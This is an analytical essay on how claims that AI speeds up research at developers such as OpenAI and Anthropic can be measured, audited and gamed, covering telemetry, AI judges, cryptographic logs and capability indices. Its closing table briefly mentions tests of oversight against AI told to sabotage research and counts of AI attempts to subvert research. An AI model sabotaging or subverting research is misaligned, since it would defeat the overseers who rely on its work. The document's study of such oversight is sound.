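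The second error began in March 2019, when Twitter let people link several accounts. If someone used one account, Twitter counted all the linked ones as active that day. It announced the mistake three years later, the week it agreed to sell itself to Elon Musk. The correction reduced its daily users in the last quarter of 2021 by 0.9%, from 216.6 million to 214.7 million. Growth over the year fell only from 12.6% to 12.5%, because the overstatement had been about the same size a year earlier.

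Twitter's count also depended partly on judgment. The company estimated from samples that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts, and warned that the true number could be higher. In early 2022, 5% would have been about 11 million accounts, six times the miscount that Twitter had just corrected to one decimal place.

### Do investors learn anything from KPIs?

Investors seem to learn from key performance indicators (KPIs), particularly when they know how a company calculates them. Givoly, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Key performance indicators as supplements to earnings* that news about many KPIs gave investors information that earnings did not. The news was less informative when companies gave no details of the calculation or changed it over time. *Key Performance Indicators and Analysts' Earnings Forecast Accuracy* reports no significant linear relationship between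 changes in companies' non-financial KPI disclosures and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. Both results can hold, because a well-defined figure can be informative even if adding more figures doesn't help.

A company can also drop a metric. In 2019 Twitter stopped reporting its monthly users, which had been falling, and reported daily users instead. A daily count may well be better for judging a business that sells advertising. But the unraveling argument applies more strongly to a dropped metric than to most other silences, because readers know that the company has the figure and could easily publish it. When a company changes its headline metric, investors should ask it to report both figures for at least a year.

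How much an outside audit would help depends on what is wrong with the metric. Facebook agreed in 2017 to let the Media Rating Council, an industry body, audit its advertising metrics. An auditor who recalculated Facebook's average viewing time from the raw records should have quickly found that the company had divided by the wrong number. A similar check could probably have found Twitter's linked accounts. At Wells Fargo, an auditor would also have needed to ask whether customers used the products, because the bank's definition counted products whether or not anyone used them.

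### Seventy billion dollars or fifty

AI developers already have trouble agreeing on annualized revenue, a much more ordinary number than research speed. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion, but in October it turned out to be almost $50 billion. Annualized revenue is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so the lower figure would mean that OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion in September, not $50 billion over a year. AI shares fell on the news, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

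Most of the difference came from sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending partly on which company controls the relationship with the customer. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

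The adjustment was reasonable, but readers of the September reports did not know about it and could not check its size. Anthropic pays its partners about 16% of the sales made through them, and those sales were half of its revenue last year, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Switching Anthropic to the narrower method would therefore lower its revenue by about 8%, whereas the wider method raised OpenAI's by 40%.

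Even if every OpenAI sale went through a partner, the partners would have to keep at least 29% of what customers paid to account for the whole $20 billion. If half the sales did, they would have to keep 57%. OpenAI's contracts may be that different from Anthropic's, or the adjustment may have included something else. A short table reconciling the two figures would show which explanation is right.

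Revenue is among the most closely regulated figures a company publishes, yet two defensible versions of it differed by $20 billion. Accountants can reconcile them by examining contracts and payments. They would have much less evidence if two developers disagreed about research acceleration.

### A speedup figure under the same rules

Suppose a developer's filing states that each engineer contributes 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, as Anthropic's prospectus does in substance. Applying the SEC's guidance to that sentence would produce something like this:

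| What the SEC normally expects | What the developer would state |
|---|---|
| Definition | Whether it counts lines or changes, and whether code that never reaches production is included |
| Calculation | Which staff are engineers, which months it compares, and whether the figure is a mean or a median |
| Usefulness to investors | Why more code should lead to better models or lower costs |
| Use by managers | Whether anyone decides on hiring, budgets or research plans with it |
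| Estimates and assumptions | How it treats generated files and code that engineers soon replace |
| Changes of method | What has changed since the company reported a multiple of 8, with the earlier figure recalculated |

The last item alone would show how much of the jump from 8 to 45 was real, which outsiders can now only guess. The item on managers may be the most awkward. If a developer's leaders judge the pace of research by an internal index of model capability and hardly look at code counts, the code count is a poor measure to give investors, much as the number of products was at a bank whose executives had begun to measure active use. The developer could say that it uses another measure and that the two give different impressions, even if it isn't hiding misconduct and has good commercial reasons to keep the index private, as it may.

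The same rules would improve a claim about uplift, though not as much. A developer would disclose the details of its staff survey and its main assumption, which is how much the staff would have produced without AI. That assumption determines nearly all of the uplift figure, while a similar assumption usually affects only part of a KPI, as Twitter's estimate of spam did.

Twitter could correct its user count because its records showed whether each account met the definition on a given day. No such record exists for uplift, so an auditor could confirm every number in the survey and still not know whether the uplift was 2 or 12. Even if a developer discovered that its original estimate was careless, it could not restate its uplift as precisely as Twitter restated its user count.

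A company's accounts also provide a delayed check on many KPIs, but a weaker one on claims of faster research. Unused bank products bring in little money, and fake users don't buy what advertisers sell, so inflated figures eventually look too high for the company's revenue. An AI developer's revenue depends on prices, chips, customers and the quality of competing models as well as on the speed of its research, so it could grow quickly for years even if the developer had exaggerated its speedup.

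Outsiders would also have fewer chances to notice a mistake in a speedup figure. Advertisers could see an implausible viewing time on their own screens, and Wells Fargo's customers could find accounts they had never opened. The people best placed to dispute a speedup figure are the developer's own staff. They could tell a journalist that much of the new code was useless, as bank employees described their ghost accounts, but they couldn't easily judge whether the whole company was moving 1.5 or 2 times as fast.

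Twitter's two corrections suggest that developers could take the precaution of recording now how long particular research tasks take by hand. Both times, Twitter could not correct its older figures because it no longer had the data. Developers probably still have their code from 2024, since programmers routinely keep old versions. They are less likely to have records of how long research tasks took when people did them by hand, and those records get harder to create every month because few people still work that way.

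## Can internal logs show how much research AI does?

Developers' systems automatically save every version of the code, log what each agent does and meter chip use. These records, known as telemetry, don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, so they avoid the main weakness of staff surveys. But a log consists of millions of small events, such as an agent editing a file at 10:42, and someone has to work out what they show about research.

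### From log entry to headline

The system first has to record an event, and it records agents much more completely than people because it logs every command an agent runs but not the experiment a researcher works out on the way home. The developer then credits the event to a person or to AI, which is hard when an agent drafts a program and a researcher rewrites half of it. The developer also has to classify the event, because agents do office administration as well as research. Adding up such different events requires a common unit, which could be hours, lines of code or the time a person would have needed. Finally, the developer divides AI's part by a total.

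Suppose that in one week, the systems of a five-researcher team log 100 hours of people working at their keyboards and 400 hours of agent sessions. Agents account for 400 of the 500 hours, so the developer could report an AI share of 80%. The table changes one choice at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

| Step | Change | AI's hours | All hours | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 400 | 500 | 80% |
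| Recording | Leave out 200 hours that agents spent waiting for a reply | 200 | 300 | 67% |
| Crediting | Credit 40 agent hours to the people who had to take over | 160 | 300 | 53% |
| Classifying | Leave out 40 agent hours spent on office dashboards | 120 | 260 | 46% |
| Weighting | Count each agent hour as the 45 minutes a person would have needed | 90 | 230 | 39% |
| Dividing | Add 70 hours that people spent reading, thinking and in meetings | 90 | 300 | 30% |

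Nobody has altered a log entry, and both 80% and 30% are correct under their own definitions. The developer could report an even higher share, perhaps close to 100%, by measuring the amount of text produced, since agents write far more than people do.

### OpenAI's 3.1 workdays

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight hours of human work. Agents therefore supplied 76% of the hours, but as eWeek points out, this doesn't establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. The count includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. If an agent splits a job among ten subagents and each has to read the same files first, the runtime goes up even if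 the result is no better.

Usage is also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If runtime is similarly uneven, the typical researcher's agents run for well under 3.1 workdays. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* attributes the $600 to "the median researcher using coding agents", which would make it higher than the median for all researchers, because it leaves out anyone who doesn't use them.

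OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments too. In August, the number per active experimenter reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025. The company points out that its supply of chips also grew significantly over that time, so agents can't be the only cause. The average per experimenter could also fall while the total rose, if agents made experiments so easy that many more people ran one or two.

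OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. It has grown since, and so have technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share in August. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which are a poor measure of decisions. Cancelling a project takes one sentence, while the code for it may take thousands of lines, so planning would look small even if agents did all of it. OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is better evidence that agents don't do all the planning.

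How often researchers ask each other for technical help may be more informative than how many hours agents work. Agents can inflate their hours just by running longer, but they can't so easily make colleagues stop asking each other for help. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the requests.

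OpenAI also had an AI agent rate whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and longer tasks. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes involved at least one human intervention. In September, OpenAI's research lead said that its models complete more than a third of day-long tasks on their own. If both figures described the same tasks, agents would succeed at more than two thirds of them when human help is allowed. But the figures may not be comparable, because the one on interventions covers six months of older models.

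These rates leave out sessions with unclear outcomes. If 60 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude models rated the work on a scale of automation. According to a Korean summary, Park's (2026) *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. AI's share was therefore 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on which level of automation is counted.

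A cutoff like this can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a judge scored AI's contribution to each task from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 or more counted as "leads". If the scores followed a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, AI would lead under 1% of tasks. If the average rose to 65, it would lead about 27%. The share of tasks AI leads would grow more than fortyfold, while its average contribution would grow by less than a third.

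Anthropic has also published agent hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation alone the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of their report. Agents at Anthropic therefore worked 95% of the research hours in August, but they led only 26% of the research that month.

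Anthropic's figure of 19 hours doesn't establish that it is six times as automated as OpenAI, at 3.1, because the 19 may include time agents spent waiting for a person. Waiting took up about 80% of agents' session time at Anthropic. If the 19 hours include waiting at that rate, agents were active for only 3.8 hours, which is close to OpenAI's figure. Wilmers and colleagues write of hours "worked", which suggests they left the waiting out, but the word is ambiguous. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

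Wilmers and colleagues made better use of the logs when they followed the same employees over time. They compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not. The first group added much more code afterwards, and people deleted or reverted the agents' code no more often than code written by hand. That is some evidence of quality, though useless code can also remain because nobody bothers to remove it. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers chose when to start using agents. Some may have started because they had a lot of code to write.

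### When Claude marks Claude's work

A model can read far more logs than people can, but its ratings need checking. If only 10% of the work were really led by Claude, and the judge mistook 18% of the rest for Claude-led work, the published figure would be 26%. February's figure of under 1% is some reassurance, because it shows that the judge wasn't calling everything Claude-led, at least if Anthropic used the same judge for both months. But borderline cases were probably rare in February, and a lenient judge would inflate the figure most when there are many of them.

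Anthropic's 76% success rate on open-ended tasks comes from a Claude judge, which counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. That is stricter than OpenAI's measure, which can include successes with human help. Both rates depend on which tasks staff choose to delegate. If staff learn what Claude is bad at and stop asking for it, the success rate rises even though the model hasn't changed.

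Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher. It found 129 moments in real sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. With so few cases, the 13-point improvement has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so it is probably real but could be small.

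The test puts researchers at a disadvantage because Anthropic picked moments when they had gone wrong. To check for bias in the judge, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were one of these two kinds, Mythos Preview would win more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in more than about 68% of their decisions (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.5).

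The check rules out a judge that always prefers Claude, but hindsight could still have biased the results. The judge had information about where the researcher's path had led, while nobody had tried Claude's. A judge that preferred the untried path only when the real one had ended badly would also favour Claude after the detours and the researcher after the strong moves. The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people, because the same hindsight affected every model's score.

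One way to check an AI judge is to compare its labels with independent records. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model classified each session from its transcript, and Anthropic then compared the labels with automatic telemetry. If a session is labeled as having changed a program, for example, the log should contain the change. Telemetry can't show whether Claude led the work, so people would have to rate some of the sessions too.

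### How to make a log hard to dispute

At present an outsider has to trust that the developer didn't edit its logs, and that it settled on its definitions before it saw the results. Cryptography can reveal edits. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. Each evening the developer could hash the day's log together with the previous day's code, and publish the result. If it later altered an entry from March, the codes recomputed from that day on would no longer match the published ones.

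A variant called a Merkle tree lets an outsider check single entries. The developer hashes each entry, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code is left, which it publishes. It can then prove that an entry was among a million by showing only that entry and about 20 of the codes.

The developer could likewise publish its counting rules and the exact version of the judge, or at least a hash of them, before the month began. It could then no longer choose between 30% and 80% after seeing both figures.

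Outsiders would then re-rate a random sample of the log entries. Nobody could read them all, since around 30,000 agents were active at once in August on one of Anthropic's platforms alone. But if 1% of the entries were fabricated in a way that a careful reader could detect, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. It would also estimate a share of 26% to within about five points. The outsiders should draw the sample after the developer has published the log's hash, and rate the entries without seeing the judge's answers.

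Park lists similar requirements for Anthropic's figures. Companies would use a shared method, and a third party or another company's model would check the judge. To check the split of computing between safety and other research, outsiders would rerun the classifier on random subsamples. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them check measurements of this kind.

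A sample of the log can't reveal sessions that the developer left out, but computing bills can help find them. If agent logs account for 700,000 chip-hours and the cloud provider's invoice shows a million, the developer has to explain the other 300,000. An invoice from another company is better evidence than a developer's record of its own data centre, but it covers only computer use, not how much thinking people did.

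Readers can check some of OpenAI's figures against each other. In August, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra after signs that it might have dangerous hacking skills. In the following week, chip use for Astra and similar models fell by 59.2% in the kind of training OpenAI analysed, while chip use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. If all three figures are right, the Astra group used about a quarter of the chips at first, and total use fell by about 2%. That agrees with OpenAI's statement that the total was largely unchanged.

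Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. According to the Korean summary of the employment report, commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold from December 2025. But the company's code counts imply that code per engineer rose about 18-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, from 2.5 to 45 times the 2024 level. Either the average commit became more than three times as large or the two series cover different code, and Anthropic could clarify which with a short explanation.

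### Proving a total without showing the entries

Individual log entries can reveal what a company is working on, which is a good reason not to publish them. A cryptographic commitment avoids some of the difficulty. It works like a sealed envelope, because the developer fixes a number now without revealing it and can't change it later. In one common scheme, the commitment to a number x is

C = g^x × h^r

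Here g and h are public numbers, r is a random number that hides x, and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime number, as hours do on a clock. Multiplying two commitments adds up what is inside them:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(x₁+x₂) × h^(r₁+r₂)

Suppose three teams' agents worked 120, 40 and 240 hours. The developer publishes a commitment for each team, made from the team's hours and a random number, then reveals only the total hours, 400, and the sum of the three random numbers. Anyone can multiply the commitments to confirm the total without learning any team's figure. The scheme is secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve.

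With commitments alone, a developer could hide an entry of minus 50 hours. To prevent this, it can add a zero-knowledge proof that each hidden number lies between zero and some sensible maximum. Such a proof convinces people that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In principle, a developer could also prove that it ran a published classification program on the committed logs and got 26%.

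Secure hardware could also let a developer prove a total without revealing its logs. Some processors have a sealed area that runs a program, keeps the data hidden even from the machine's owner, and signs a statement of which program it ran and what the output was. Outsiders could inspect the counting program, the developer would feed in its logs, and outsiders would see only the total. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but people have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have broken such hardware several times, and a developer with the machine in its own building has the best opportunity to tamper with it.

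Hash-based logs are mature, and web browsers rely on them to detect fraudulent website certificates. Cryptocurrencies use zero-knowledge proofs to check private payments, and some exchanges have used them to prove the sum of their customers' balances, which is much like proving a sum of agent hours. Proving what a large language model did is far harder, because the proof has to cover billions of calculations for every word and takes much more computing than running the model. A developer could hardly do this for every session that a Claude-sized judge rates, but it could use zero-knowledge proofs for simple counts and have outsiders re-rate a sample of the judged sessions.

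Secrecy is therefore a weaker excuse than it looks for simple totals, although building the system would still take money and engineers' time. The cryptography can't verify that an entry was true when the developer sealed it. If the log counts waiting as work, the system will produce a valid proof of an inflated total.

### What busy agents don't tell you

On 22 September, within weeks of publishing the 26% figure, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The two statements are compatible. If Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly, the company would be 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). It could be faster than that, because Claude also helped with most of the rest, or it could be no faster than before. If researchers did the same 100 tasks as before and had Claude produce 35 charts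 that nobody needed, Claude would lead 26% of the 135 tasks and save no time.

Critics have raised this problem for several measures of AI's share. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. A reader of another Redwood Research post called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. That seems too harsh, since a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a real change in how the company works. But the figure is a much better guide to who does the work than to how fast the research goes. Access to the full records doesn't remove the difficulty, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

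A published figure can also become a target. OpenAI has repeated the 3.1 workdays figure in an essay about its business, and managers may want a number that impresses customers to rise. A developer could move such figures in either direction without falsifying a log entry. Agent hours are very easy to raise, since anyone can leave a few agents running overnight. A developer that would rather look slow could have a person approve each plan, which might turn work that Claude led into work on which it only collaborated.

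A developer could also mislead readers with genuine logs by choosing a good week to report. Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety's share of the chips it uses for AI research and development covers 13 to 20 July. Suppose that such a share averaged 6% and typically varied by two points from week to week. The best of ten weeks would then be about 9%, and a developer could publish that figure alone. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and 6% is not much to boast about. But if a company named the week beforehand, or published every week, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether it had picked a good one.

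## Which measurements show that progress itself is faster?

Agents that do a lot of work speed up AI progress only if they help a developer produce better models sooner. Testing this requires scoring successive models on a common scale and checking whether scores now rise faster than before. No single benchmark works for long, because models often go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. Indexes such as Epoch's therefore combine many benchmarks.

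### From test scores to a slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch's index. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The model scores 95% if α × (C − D) is 3, and 98% if it is 4. Once models have nearly solved a benchmark, even a large gain in capability hardly changes their scores.

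Ho and colleagues then found the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that together best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if enough other models were tested on the benchmarks of both. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch publishes its index on a scale with larger numbers and now estimates the uncertainty with a Bayesian model (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

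Suppose a developer's best model scores 120 at first, 144 eighteen months later and 174 a year after that. The best score rises by 16 points a year in the first period (24 ÷ 1.5) and by 30 in the second, so progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast (30 ÷ 16).

The ratio of 1.9 depends on a point meaning the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the ratio, but squaring the scores would raise it to 2.3, even though the models would stay in the same order. Ho and colleagues get the original scale rather than the squared one because their formula assumes a particular S-shaped curve, which they chose for simplicity. Their scale has some outside support, because capability on it closely tracks the logarithm of the length of tasks a model can complete (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

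### Anthropic's slope since October 2025

METR measured acceleration at Anthropic with AECI, the company's own version of this index. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers the uncertainty under METR's main method. Other analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

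In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) used Claude to replot METR's graph and put the recent slope at about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 therefore implies an earlier slope of about 15. In April, Anthropic put its own trend at 13.6 points a year. If the scale has not changed since, using that figure would raise the ratio to 2.1. A difference of less than two points in the earlier slope can therefore determine whether Anthropic crosses its twofold threshold.

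A single jump can also make the line steeper. In the example above, suppose the underlying pace stayed at 16 points a year, but one unusually large model added another 14 points. The developer would still gain 30 points that year, and the ratio would still be 1.9, but the next year's gain would fall back to 16.

Mythos Preview may have been such a jump, since it scored well above Anthropic's trend. According to dprkay, METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change of slope, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. If the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the factor is 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled. There are too few models to choose confidently between these accounts, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise.

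### Models that outsiders can't test

Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could argue for one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder. Including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to METR's 1.9. So part of the case for acceleration depends on models that outsiders can't test.

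The unreleased models do not seem to be far ahead of the public ones. Two of them have the same dates on METR's graph as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. They can still affect the measured pace, because a trend line fitted to a short period depends heavily on its last few points. If the final model in the example scored 177 instead of 174, the ratio would rise from 1.9 to 2.1.

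Inconsistent dating can also make steady progress look faster. Suppose a developer improves at a steady 16 points a year and releases each model four months after finishing it. If an analyst dates the old models by release but the newest internal one by completion, the last year on the graph contains 16 months of work. Progress that year then appears to be 21 points, or 1.3 times the true rate. The analyst can avoid this error by including unreleased models from both periods or by dating every model by when the developer finished it.

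Besides the 1.7 for Haiku, Anthropic's system cards gave 1.9 or 4.3 for Mythos Preview, depending on the starting point, and at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5. All of these figures except the 4.3 are compatible with METR's interval. But they come from one company and largely from the same models, so they aren't independent confirmation.

### Epoch's search for a bend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress since 2023 fits a straight line or something steeper. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used each to predict the next six months, then added a data point and repeated. This is a better test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

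Three of Epoch's four measures had accelerated: its own index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests the result may be because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

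Epoch's result complicates the interpretation of METR's figure because reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period. If Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year in the first half of that period and by 20 in the second, the average would be 15. A later slope of 29 would then be 1.9 times the average, but only about 1.5 times the pace just before October 2025. (A one-off jump during the baseline period would instead make the earlier slope look steeper and the acceleration smaller.) This matters because Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the fastest rate it sustained without much help from AI. METR mentions an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high.

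The measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is more optimistic about such measures. It proposes using Epoch's index to judge whether developers have crossed their acceleration thresholds, and argues that benchmarks can reveal the rate of progress even if they miss some important abilities. That is true as long as the abilities they miss improve at a similar pace to those they measure.

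There is some evidence that Epoch's index exaggerates how fast models are getting better at real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that the index predicts models can manage with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect an acceleration estimate, because multiplying every task length by 33 leaves the growth rate unchanged. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

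### Do longer tasks tell the same story?

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than an index such as Epoch's. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that Epoch's index can combine many benchmarks because it is not tied to a real-world unit such as hours, but that this also makes its scores harder to understand.

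Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. Horizons are therefore doubling about 3.3 times a year instead of three, which is only about 1.1 times as fast.

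Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into task length also implies that horizons double about every four months at the old pace. If progress had become twice as fast, they should double every two months, and even at 1.4 times the old pace they should double every 2.9 months. The public horizons are therefore hard to reconcile with a general doubling of the pace. They don't contradict a doubling at Anthropic, because they come from public models, and a trend fitted over a long period can hide a recent change. METR also added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test, so the two doubling times are not strictly comparable.

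Measuring horizons gets harder as models improve. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake early in the year, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals between five and six weeks of progress. If the cut applied only to the end of a one-year trend, the measured pace would fall by 11%.

The November update also included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably more like these tasks than like writing code to a specification.

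### Less computing for the same score

A developer can also measure how much computing it takes to reach a fixed score. Suppose that amount used to fall each year to a third of what it was the year before, and now falls to a ninth. The pace has doubled, because dividing by nine is the same as dividing by three twice. Percentages make the change look much smaller, since the annual reduction rises only from 67% to 89%.

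This measure reflects the quality of the research more closely than AECI does, since a model can gain AECI points just because the developer trained it on more chips. However, some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A developer could therefore seem to be making faster algorithmic progress just because it now trains larger models.

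To check the saving, outsiders would need training records or enough chips to retrain some models. Chan and colleagues also warn that a model can become cheaper to train without the best achievable score rising.

### The same task, model after model

A simpler test is to give each new model the same research problem. In its June essay, Anthropic described asking Claude models to make a small training program run faster. The speedup rose from about 3 times to 52 times.

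The models clearly improved, but two results can't show that progress accelerated. That takes at least three, so that an earlier gain can be compared with a later one. The size of the improvement also depends on how it is measured. If the program originally took an hour, the earlier model cut it to 20 minutes and the later one to just over a minute. The later model's speedup was 17 times as large, but the share of running time removed rose from 67% to 98%. Eventually the program can't run any faster on the same chips, and further progress won't show up in this measure.

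Outsiders could easily repeat such a test on public models if Anthropic published the program and the time each model was allowed. They would also need a secret version of the problem, because later models' training data may include good solutions.

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without AI, which none of these measures can. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same research tasks. If people with AI do better than people alone, AI helps. If AI alone does as well as the two together, people no longer add much to that kind of task.

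Such a trial is harder to run on a whole company's research. A developer could withhold its newest model from half of its teams for three months, but the teams share code and ideas. If a team with the model finds a better training method and everyone adopts it, both halves speed up and the trial underestimates the effect.

### Fourteen proxies

Each of these measures is a proxy for research acceleration. The table lists all 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 and how sensitive they rated the information for each.

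| Metric | What it indicates | How an outsider could check it | How a developer could game it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the research | Rerun the tests | Train on the tests, or publish only good scores | Low |
| Trials of people, AI and both together | How much AI helps on set tasks | Check the random draw and regrade the work | Choose tasks that suit AI, or leave them out | Low to moderate |
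| Tests of oversight | How often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research | Supply new attacks | Prepare for known attacks | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much supervision AI needs | Rerun the tests | Train models to pass them | Low to moderate |
| Computing needed for a fixed score | How fast training methods improve | Examine training records | Pick the benchmark with the largest saving | Low to moderate |
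| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps | Run the survey | Ask leading questions | Low |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI helps to steer the research | Interview the people who decided | Have a person sign off AI's choice | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people have handed to AI | Inspect a sample of records | Relabel activities | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Whether human review keeps up | Review a random sample again | Define defects narrowly | Moderate to high |
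| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much supervision AI needs in practice | Search a sample of logs | Look less hard | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the work | Check payroll totals | Change job titles | Moderate to high |
| How the developer uses its chips | Whether more of them run AI for internal work | Compare records with cloud invoices | Reclassify jobs | High |
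| Computing's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing labour | Audit the accounts | Move costs between research and products | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | How much autonomy AI has on paper | Compare the rules with a sample of actions | Require approvals that people give automatically | Moderate to high |

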